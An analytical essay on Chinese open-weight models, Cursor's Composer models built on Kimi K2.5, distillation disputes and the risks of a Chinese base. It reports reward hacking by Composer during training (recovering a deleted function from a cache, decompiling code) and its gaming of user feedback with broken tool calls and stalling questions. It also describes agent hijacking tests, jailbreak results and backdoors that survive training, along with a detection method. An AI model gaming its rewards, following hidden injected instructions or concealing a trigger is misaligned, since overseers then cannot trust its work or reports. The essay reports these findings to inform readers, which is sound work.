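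The only broad statistics are counts of published derivatives, which are modified versions of a model that people have uploaded for others to use. In August Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which gives Meta about 58,000. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. It may be using a broader definition, because Hugging Face's March report had two totals for Qwen, more than 113,000 derivatives in the narrow sense and over 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags.

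Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites figures from Lambert and Brand's project showing an even steeper rise in Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations, from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That would make a Chinese family the usual starting point for published derivatives. Most of the people who publish them are hobbyists and researchers, and half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. Companies that adapt a model for commercial use, as Cursor did, generally don't publish the result, so Hugging Face cannot count it.

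Composer 2 adds the most to this question by showing that statistics on downloads, tokens and derivatives can miss a large commercial product, since none of its users' activity appears in them. They may well miss other products too, but nobody knows how many, so this case is not evidence that there are many. The base models Cursor compared were all Chinese, which also suggests that other companies looking for a strong open base in early 2026 would probably have chosen a Chinese one.

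Delangue's description of open weights is more modest than his claim about what shapes the stack. In the summer he argued against regulating open weights by comparing them to steel, companies that sell access to models to parts suppliers, and finished applications to cars. He wrote that weights are "raw research output, closer to science than product". In that comparison, Moonshot is a steel mill. This understates Kimi K2.5, which could already program and use tools when Cursor got it. But the comparison is right that this kind of influence is limited, because the company that builds the product still decides what it is for, whom it serves and how it behaves.

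### Setting the limit of what AI can do

Chinese open-weight models came close to the frontier in 2026 but did not take the lead. DW reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, rivalled Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, on key benchmarks. According to The Next Web, Kimi K3 also ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a programming leaderboard where voters compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

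Estimates of the gap depend on the skill in question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios compared that estimate with K3's results only ten weeks later, as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. The estimate and the results aren't directly comparable, since a model can equal its rivals at ordinary programming and still be much worse at breaking into computers. The computer scientist Ion Stoica, quoted by 钛媒体, thought China's lag in open-source AI had shrunk to two or three months, from six to nine.

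American developers made further progress in the autumn, and at the start of December the strongest publicly available models were still closed and American. The best open-weight models were Chinese and remained some months behind. Delangue's forecast that China might lead at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027 had not come true by early December, but it covers another year.

He expected this because Chinese laboratories publish their work and build on one another's, while the large American ones are "building in silos", The Next Web reported. This is a reasonable explanation of how Chinese developers caught up, because each can start from what the others have already found. It is less clear that openness would keep them in front, because closed competitors can also use the published methods and do not have to share their own.

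Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the customer. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, a difference of one or two per cent in knowledge was not worth paying ten to twenty times more. Chinese models may influence these customers more than frontier models do. But OpenRouter's spending figures show that many others do pay the higher price. A model that reaches a level of capability some months after another makes that level cheaper and more widely available, but does not extend what AI can do.

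### Influence in the other direction

The most serious objection to the claim is that Chinese models may owe some of their quality to American ones. On 23 February 2026, four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of secretly using Claude to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's output to train competing models without permission.

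The simplest form of distillation is to send a strong model thousands of questions, keep the good answers and train a weaker model to reproduce them. A developer can also ask the strong model to write out its reasoning step by step, so that the weaker one learns the method as well as the answer. A third method is to use the strong model to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic described DeepSeek using the last two methods.

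Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of the exchanges. Its requests focused on programming and data analysis, reasoning and tool use by agents, computer use, and vision. In a later phase, Anthropic said, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic traced the accounts through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.

The accusation is specific, and a company would take a considerable risk by inventing it. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the account records, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and it used the post to argue for restrictions it had long supported on selling advanced chips to China. 钛媒体, though unsympathetic to Anthropic, did not call the allegation false and concluded that outsiders could not settle it.

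If it is true, the 3.4 million exchanges may have added very little text to Moonshot's training data. Anthropic gave no token count, but at an assumed average of 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 15 trillion that Moonshot used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5. Carefully chosen examples can still help far more than their volume suggests. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for further training of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

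The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review found that distillation in China had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, but that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful chips. The likeliest reading is therefore that Kimi could have acquired useful agent behaviors through distillation from Claude, while its broad knowledge came from Moonshot's own pretraining. Cursor also expected to retrain those agent behaviors.

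The American government adopted the accusation during the year. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, issued a memo on the practice. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also doubted that abilities gained this way would last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking it. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI's international name). CyberScoop reported that the advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to MeriTalk, the alleged distillation involved billions of tokens over millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

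China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, calling the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li added that the advisory contained no evidence and itself described distillation as a legitimate research method. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the campaign as a sign of American unease about Chinese open models.

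The reply is correct that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic itself acknowledged in February that developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the reply does not address the accusation, which concerns fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Chinese officials had gone a little further in private, telling American officials at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitment, according to AsiaOne.

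The more important disagreement is over how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert who has long warned about China, as calling it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress, a view closer to theirs than to Washington's. None of them has published an estimate, and a reliable one would require comparing models trained with and without American output.

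Western companies also distill Chinese models. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that in July China's Ministry of Commerce said many American companies had done so. The ministry gave little public proof, and American agencies gave about as little in September. Sequoia Capital, an American investor, likewise describes Western laboratories using Chinese models as teachers and as sources of artificial training data. Its example is Inkling, a model that the American startup Thinking Machines pretrained independently. 钛媒体 went further and argued that if distillation means building on earlier models, Silicon Valley was its largest site in 2026. That definition is too broad, because Cursor used weights that Moonshot had published for others to use, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot took answers it had no right to train on.

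If Anthropic is right, some of what Claude had learned about programming went into Kimi K2.5, and from there into Composer 2, a competitor of Claude. Anthropic would then deserve some of the credit for Kimi's influence on Composer 2. Kimi's influence would still matter, because Cursor could download Kimi but not Claude.

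## Whether adapting models now matters more than training them from scratch

Cursor downloaded Kimi K2.5, so it could put its own effort into adapting it. In March, Delangue concluded that the frontier now lies in this kind of work. Cursor's later work is the best test of that idea. In May 2026 it made a much better model from the same Kimi checkpoint. By then it was also helping to train a far larger model from scratch.

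### Two meanings of "frontier"

The frontier usually means the most capable model in existence, whatever it costs to run, so a model that is nearly as good but much cheaper is still behind it.

"Frontier" can also mean the best result a customer can buy for one kind of task at a given price. A model is on this price frontier if no other model scores higher at the same or lower cost per task, or gets the same score at a lower cost. Several models can be on the frontier at once, from cheap ones with modest scores to expensive ones with the best scores.

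Composer 2.5, which Cursor released on 18 May 2026, scored 63 on an index for coding agents that the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from three programming benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Both rivals ran in their own developers' coding tools at high effort settings, which let a model reason for longer. A task cost $0.44 on average with the fast version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7. Every model that scored higher than Composer 2.5 cost far more, and the only one that usually cost less, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored lower.

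Delangue's claim is much stronger if he meant the price frontier. A company can compete there by doing one job well and cheaply, and most customers fixing routine bugs don't need the most capable model. But the claim still depends on good base models staying freely available, on adaptation supplying most of what users value, and on speed and product data determining which companies succeed.

### What Cursor added with Composer 2.5

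Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so all of its gains over Composer 2 come from Cursor. The table shows scores from Cursor's product page for Composer. The two rivals' CursorBench scores are at default effort, with higher-effort scores in brackets. Their public benchmark scores are the ones their developers reported.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench 3.1 |
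|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 52.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 69.3 | 79.8 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | 80.5 | 61.6 (64.8) |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 59.2 (64.3) |

CursorBench 3.1 has harder tasks than the version Cursor used in March, so Composer 2 scores lower here than it did at launch. In two months Cursor raised its scores by 6 to 11 points on each test and matched Opus 4.7 on both public benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 was still 13 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored higher than both rivals at their default settings but lower than both at higher effort.

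Artificial Analysis's results matter more than Cursor's own, and they also favour Composer 2.5 on price and speed. Composer 2.5 needed 6.7 minutes per task, compared with 17.7 for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. According to Artificial Analysis, as quoted on Cursor's page, the model costs 10 to 60 times less than the higher-effort rivals ranked above it. The factor of 10 fits the fast version, while the factor of 60 probably refers to the standard version, which costs a sixth as much for new input and output.

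handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter review, quotes a Hacker News commenter who thought Composer 2.5 "wasn't even close in practice" to its benchmark scores. Other users praised its changes across many files but found that its work on login systems and server logic got worse during long tasks. These reports are anecdotal, but they concern messy work that benchmarks tend to miss.

### What the 85% means

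Cursor says 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into its own training. The remaining 15% was split evenly between training Kimi K2 and training it further to produce K2.5, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. Moonshot AI used about 15 trillion tokens for each step, so the even split suggests that Cursor counted all of the base's pretraining. In March, it was unclear whether Lee Robinson's "quarter" included all of it.

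Both Composers use the same base, so their compute can be measured in multiples of the base's compute, *B*. If the base makes up a share *f* of a model's total compute, the total is *B*/*f* and Cursor's part is *B*(1 − *f*)/*f*. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for *B*.

| Model | Base's share | Cursor's part | Total | Total in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 3 *B* | 4 *B* | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
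| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 5.7 *B* | 6.7 *B* | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The rise in Cursor's share of the computing from 75% to 85% means that its own part nearly doubled, while the total grew by two thirds. Twenty times as much RL had raised Composer 1.5's score on an earlier CursorBench by only about 6 points, so the 11-point gain this time probably came from better methods as well as more computing. Cursor has published no test that separates the two.

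### Harder tasks and feedback in words

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. Cursor's RL compares each attempt with the average for the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt succeeds. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the average squared difference from the mean is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. That is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.05 when it succeeds 95% of the time.

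Cursor made some of the new tasks by having an agent remove one feature from a codebase with a large set of tests, without breaking the rest. Composer then had to rebuild the feature, and the tests scored the result. The model sometimes took shortcuts. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents, but such shortcuts get harder to find as the model improves.

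The other main change deals with mistakes in long attempts. A model may call hundreds of tools during one job and once ask for a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error message, carries on and finishes the job, so the final reward hardly registers the mistake. Cursor used textual feedback to correct that one moment:

1. Cursor finds the turn where the model went wrong.
2. It inserts a short hint into the text the model reads at that point, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
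3. With the hint in view, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor treats these new probabilities as the teacher.
4. The same model without the hint is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, for that turn only.
5. The usual reward for the whole attempt still applies alongside this correction.

The gap between student and teacher is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One common form is

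D = Σ *S*(*i*) log(*S*(*i*) / *T*(*i*)),

where *S*(*i*) and *T*(*i*) are the probabilities that student and teacher give to option *i*. Suppose the student gives the wrong tool 0.6 and the right one 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then about 0.75, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree with the teacher. After enough such corrections, the model should behave as if it had the hint when it doesn't.

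The teacher is the same model with a short hint in its prompt, so this method can only train the model to show without the hint the skills and knowledge it already shows with it. Here too, Cursor depends on what the model gained from the base and from Cursor's continued pretraining.

Part of the low price also comes from Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design, which keeps the cost of each token down. So for programming, adaptation adds a great deal that users value, on top of a base that already made the product affordable.

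### Learning from live users

Cursor can also train on how its customers use its models. Simulated users never behave quite like real ones, and a model trained with them can pick up habits that work only in simulation. In what Cursor calls real-time RL, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from a version close to the one being trained. Older data could correct mistakes that the model no longer makes.

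The measured gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The model also learned to game real users' reactions by making broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. But a company can repeat a small improvement many times, and only companies with a popular product can train this way. Moonshot doesn't see what customers do with Kimi on other companies' machines.

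But this advantage belongs to companies with products, whether or not they pretrain. Anthropic has Claude Code and OpenAI has Codex, so both can watch developers accept or reject their models' work. The data is also useful for more than adaptation. For the first model it trained with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, Cursor and its partner used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers worked with agents. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis by the investment research firm Sacra, treats that data as a main reason for the purchase.

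Speed doesn't clearly favour adaptation either. Composer 2.5 came 60 days after Composer 2. Once Cursor was working with SpaceXAI, the next three models followed after 51, 35 and 40 days. Pretraining takes longer than these intervals suggest, since it can continue while an older model is on sale. But a company with enough chips can pretrain and still release new models as fast as Cursor did when it relied on Kimi.

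### Who trains the next base

Delangue's race to adapt models depends on a steady supply of strong base models, which existed in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April and, in July, the much larger Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models. K3.1 Pro followed and sold well for programming. A company that started over from one of these models would begin well ahead of where Cursor did in January.

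All of this progress depended on Moonshot continuing to pretrain. If every developer had concluded in March that adaptation was enough, there would have been no K3 to adapt. Moonshot can pay for pretraining because it sells its own models directly, which means it also competes with the companies that build on its weights.

A better base can also weaken an adapted model's main advantage, its low price. Moonshot charges the same per token for K3 as Cursor charges for the fast version of Composer 2.5. A company building on K3 would have to pay to run a much larger model, and hosts might pass on what they owe Moonshot. Adapted models could still be good and cheap, but a company that wants a low price may have to stay with a smaller base and accept less capability.

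The assumption that base models would stay available therefore held through 2026, though the terms became less generous. It is safer for companies that can use a base model some months old than for those that need the best one.

### Cursor turns to pretraining

Cursor had never said that adaptation was enough, and in March Robinson promised that the company would also pretrain models from scratch. When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX in April, it wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". Under the agreement, SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

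In its May launch post for Composer 2.5, Cursor said that it and SpaceXAI were training "a significantly larger model from scratch, using 10x more total compute". They were using Colossus 2, a data centre that Cursor described as equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips.

If "10x" means ten times the total for Composer 2.5, the new model needed about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. About 4,000 chips could have done Cursor's training for Composer 2 in time. The same number would take about three years to train the new model, while 100,000 chips would take about six weeks. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $200 million to $450 million, excluding failed experiments.

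The estimate also shows why a free base matters less to a company with that much computing. Pretraining Kimi K2.5 took about 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, but the same amount would be only 1.5% of the new model's. Such a company saves little compute by starting from someone else's weights, and pretraining its own base lets it choose the model's size and design.

On 16 June, at Cursor's first conference, chief executive Michael Truell announced that the new model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters and had been pretrained on over 100,000 chips. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 stressed in its account of the event, *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026), that the model no longer used Kimi as its base.

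Truell now regarded scale as the only lasting advantage, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of Delangue's view. Truell said only Anthropic had a model with around 10 trillion parameters, and he expected that model, Mythos, to keep improving as the company added RL. He also said recent Opus and GPT models had fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Others immediately asked how he could know, since neither developer publishes these figures.

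If Truell's lower figures are right, they partly support the case for adaptation. Kimi K2.5 already had a trillion parameters, so much of the gap between it and Opus would come from training and data, which a company adapting the model can improve. Truell also criticised Google for failing to turn its post-training into a reliable product, so he evidently didn't think a big pretrained model was enough by itself. He had an obvious reason to praise scale that week, though, because SpaceX had just decided to buy his company.

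### The SpaceX purchase and the Grok models

SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor in June, two trading days after its stock market debut, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). It paid in shares, and the purchase closed on 14 August. Estimates of Cursor's annualized revenue at the time of the deal range from IDC's $2.6 billion to Sacra's $4 billion. Sacra explains that Cursor needed computing power and an owner that could carry its losses, while SpaceX needed data from developers and a product they already used.

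SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, whose best model at the time was built on a Chinese base model that anyone could download. The deal gave SpaceX Cursor's customers, their data and the team that had trained Composer, none of which it could have downloaded. This is strong evidence that adaptation and products are valuable, but SpaceX immediately combined them with pretraining.

The first result was Grok 4.5, released on 8 July. It is almost certainly the model that Truell described, because the companies trained it jointly and put it into both Cursor and Grok Build, SpaceX's own coding tool, three weeks after the conference. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the company's first model for more than software engineering. The training data also included research papers, science problems and other office work. Cursor had argued for specialist models while making Composer, but it trained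 this much larger model for a wider range of work.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". SpaceXAI's own chart showed the model beating Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Its CursorBench result was unreliable because Cursor had accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase in the training data. Cursor disclosed the mistake and said it couldn't tell how much this had raised the score.

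Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) appeared on 21 September, when the next model came out. Cursor and SpaceXAI had given Grok 4.7 a new, larger base and a longer RL run on problems that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares it with the leading closed models of the time:

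| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| Harvey (legal work) | 15.8 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

Changing the base and extending RL nearly doubled the Terminal-Bench score in 40 days, but these results can't show how much each change contributed. Grok 4.7 was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on programming, but Anthropic's model was well ahead on two of the three tests, including the one with the longest tasks. A few months of pretraining on a huge number of chips had brought Cursor close to the best models, but not ahead of them.

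Anthropic and OpenAI had been pretraining models, adapting them and selling their own coding products for longer than Cursor. The essay *Cursor and SpaceX* argues that Claude Code and Codex had already overtaken Cursor, and that Cursor had to build its own models to compete. The strongest evidence against Delangue's claim, as a claim about capability, is that the companies with the best models were doing all three, and adaptation alone hadn't let anyone pass them.

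At the end of November SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, previously the name of its terminal tool. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) emphasised that the editor kept the agent harness that had made it popular. The terminal tool now uses that harness too, and supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November but extended it without setting a new end date, which gives the new owner another reason to have strong models of its own.

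Cursor's business kept growing through its sale to SpaceX. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reported that Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between the closing of the purchase and the end of September, a pace of about $4.6 billion a year. Customers could still choose other companies' models, so the figure reflects the strength of the product more than that of Grok or Composer.

### A stage or a division of labour

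*Cursor and SpaceX* describes how Cursor started with post-training for the first Composer, added continued pretraining for Composer 2, and then began to pretrain from scratch. On this reading, adaptation is how a company learns to train models and earns money until it can afford to train its own from scratch. Cursor could reuse what it learned at each step. It had earlier Composers set up practice environments for later ones, and groups of agents built the difficult tasks for Grok 4.5.

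But Cursor didn't pay for the last step out of its own earnings. The essay estimates that competing with the best laboratories takes billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Cursor, despite billions in revenue, had to join a larger company to get it. Few product companies will receive such an offer. A startup like actAVA AI, which trained a small add-on to Kimi K2.6 for healthcare, will probably keep adapting other developers' models rather than pretrain its own, for as long as those models are good and cheap enough.

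Cursor hasn't given up small adapted models either. When it released Grok 4.5, it said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size. Price may be the reason, since many jobs don't justify paying for the more expensive model. At its highest effort setting, Grok 4.7 cost $10.19 per task on CursorBench 4.1, while Composer 2.5 had cost less than a dollar on an earlier version with different tasks. But in early December, more than six months after its release, Composer 2.5 was still the newest Composer.

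Whether adaptation matters more than pretraining depends on what a company sells. A company that wants to offer the most capable model has to pretrain, with adaptation at best a step towards that, while one that sells good results on a particular task at a low price can keep adapting models as long as others publish strong bases. Cursor now does both, and it may not need an outside base for its cheaper models much longer. Observers quoted by 虎嗅网 believed that SpaceXAI planned to put one pretrained base through two separate RL programmes, one for Grok and one for Cursor. Cursor's researchers would then still be adapting a base, but one their own company owns.

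## The risks of relying on a Chinese base model

Composer 2.5, which Cursor was still selling in December 2026, is built on Kimi K2.5, so Cursor's cheaper models still depend on a Chinese base. Critics worried that users' code might reach China, that the weights might contain biased or hidden behaviour, that Chinese developers might stop releasing new models, and that American law or politics might penalise companies for using Chinese models. They often conflated these risks. Running the weights on American servers largely addresses the first, but it doesn't remove bias or hidden behaviour from the model or reduce the legal and political risk, and it protects access only to models a company already has.

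### Where users' code goes

A model's weights are a list of numbers that can't send data anywhere, so whoever runs them controls where the text goes. When a programmer uses Composer 2, the code goes to Cursor and to the machines of its American host, Fireworks AI. Moonshot AI would receive it only if one of those companies passed it on. Microsoft also sells Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as a model that Microsoft secures and manages on its Azure cloud. By contrast, someone who pastes the same code into Moonshot's own chatbot sends it to Moonshot.

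Coding agents need more care than chatbots because they can run commands and connect to the internet. If someone tricks an agent, or it has learned harmful behavior, it could upload a company's code as easily from a server in the United States as from one in China. The company therefore has to limit which addresses the agent can reach and which commands it can run without approval.

### The American government's tests

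The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. None of the five assessments below evaluated Kimi K2.5 or any Composer model.

| Model assessed | Published | What CAISI measured | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, censorship | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and American models 8% |
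| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, censorship | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber skills, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack |

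The most widely repeated number comes from CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, which compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents followed the instructions, since rates of 24% against 2% and 96% against 8% would both be twelvefold differences.

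Tunguz cited the figure in March as a finding about "Chinese models", but the results for GLM-5.2 show that this was too broad. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI placed agents in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents. It chose the best of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, then tried them on four malicious tasks. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

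Those security tests included Kimi K2.6, the direct successor to K2.5. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust than other open-weight models, so K2.6 probably did worse than GLM-5.2. This is the closest evidence these assessments offer about K2.5, but it doesn't show how robust Composer 2 is. Cursor changed all of the base model's parameters and trained it with different tools, which could have made it easier or harder to hijack.

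CAISI works in a political setting, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But the centre has also published results that favour Chinese developers. Although it found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, a year later it found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The GLM-5.2 security result was also favourable.

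### Behaviour that stays in the weights

A model's learned behavior is stored in its weights, so it stays the same wherever the model runs. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political bias by asking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position and counting how many of the party's talking points the answers agreed with. The model was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528 in Chinese but much less so in English. Kimi K2.5 comes from the same Kimi K2 base but had its own later training, so its scores could differ.

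Hosting a model in America removes any filter that a Chinese company applies to its own service, but not censorship that the model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Naseh and colleagues found censorship in DeepSeek R1 in several languages, and that it passed to models distilled from R1. This suggests that the censorship came at least partly from training.

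Few programmers ask a coding agent about Taiwan, so the greater risk for Cursor's users is that political training could affect code. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This may be unintentional, because training a model to avoid a subject could plausibly impair its other work involving that subject. A developer can check for the effect by giving the model the same programming task with and without the sensitive words and comparing the results.

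Further training can reduce a bias that the developer knows about. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how some independent groups fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had refused, while others removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Both approaches reduced the refusals and largely preserved the model's other abilities. But these groups set out to change the political answers, whereas Cursor rewarded its model for good code, so there is no particular reason to expect Cursor's training to change the model's answers about Tiananmen Square.

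A backdoor is harder to remove because the developer doesn't know what to look for. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, makes it do something different, such as insert a security flaw. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behaviour to correct it. In those experiments, adversarial training sometimes taught the model to hide its trigger better.

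A backdoor can survive further training because training corrects only what the model does on the examples it sees. If the trigger never appears in those examples, the model never makes the mistake, so training doesn't correct it. Cursor's training could have overwritten a backdoor by accident, but updating every parameter doesn't guarantee that.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a way to search for such behaviour without knowing the trigger. They start with a second public model that they assume is clean, and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a new prompt *x* and measure how far apart they are:

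*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*ᵣ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*)‖

Here *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the numbers that the reference and the suspect produce at one layer, and the sum runs over all layers. The score is small on ordinary prompts because the reference was trained to imitate the suspect. It rises near a trigger because that training included no examples of the suspect's behavior there.

The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts and checked whether those related to the hidden behaviour ranked highest. A perfect ranking would get 1. For one backdoor planted in a Llama 2 model, the ranking got 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. For political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it got 0.54, against 0.16. The method therefore narrows the search for hidden behaviour but does not settle it. The Qwen model tested also has only 7 billion parameters, about 1/150 as many as Kimi K2.5.

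Cursor can't rule out a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 by pointing to the amount of training it did, though none of this is evidence that the model contains one. Cursor would have the same problem with any model that another company trained, including an American one. Users can at least inspect the weights of an open-weight model, whereas customers of Claude or GPT have to rely on what the developer reports.

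### Losing access to a model

Moonshot AI retired Kimi K2.5 on all its platforms on 31 August 2026, seven months after releasing it. Requests for it now return a "not found" error, and Moonshot AI tells customers in its changelog to move to Kimi K3. Some American hosts had dropped K2.5 earlier. Cloudflare announced in *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) that from 30 May it would send requests for K2.5 to the more expensive K2.6. In *Model API Deprecation (GLM 5.1, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super 120B)*, Baseten set 24 July as the last day for K2.5 and also for an American model from Nvidia.

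All three companies ended a service, but none of them could withdraw weights that others had already downloaded. In late August, Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face still had instructions for running K2.5. Even if Moonshot took that page down, existing copies would keep working, and the licence sets no end date. A company without its own machines can pay someone to run an old model. For example, Baseten's *Model API Deprecation Notice (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)* offered a dedicated deployment to customers who wanted to keep using Kimi K2 Thinking after Baseten dropped it in March.

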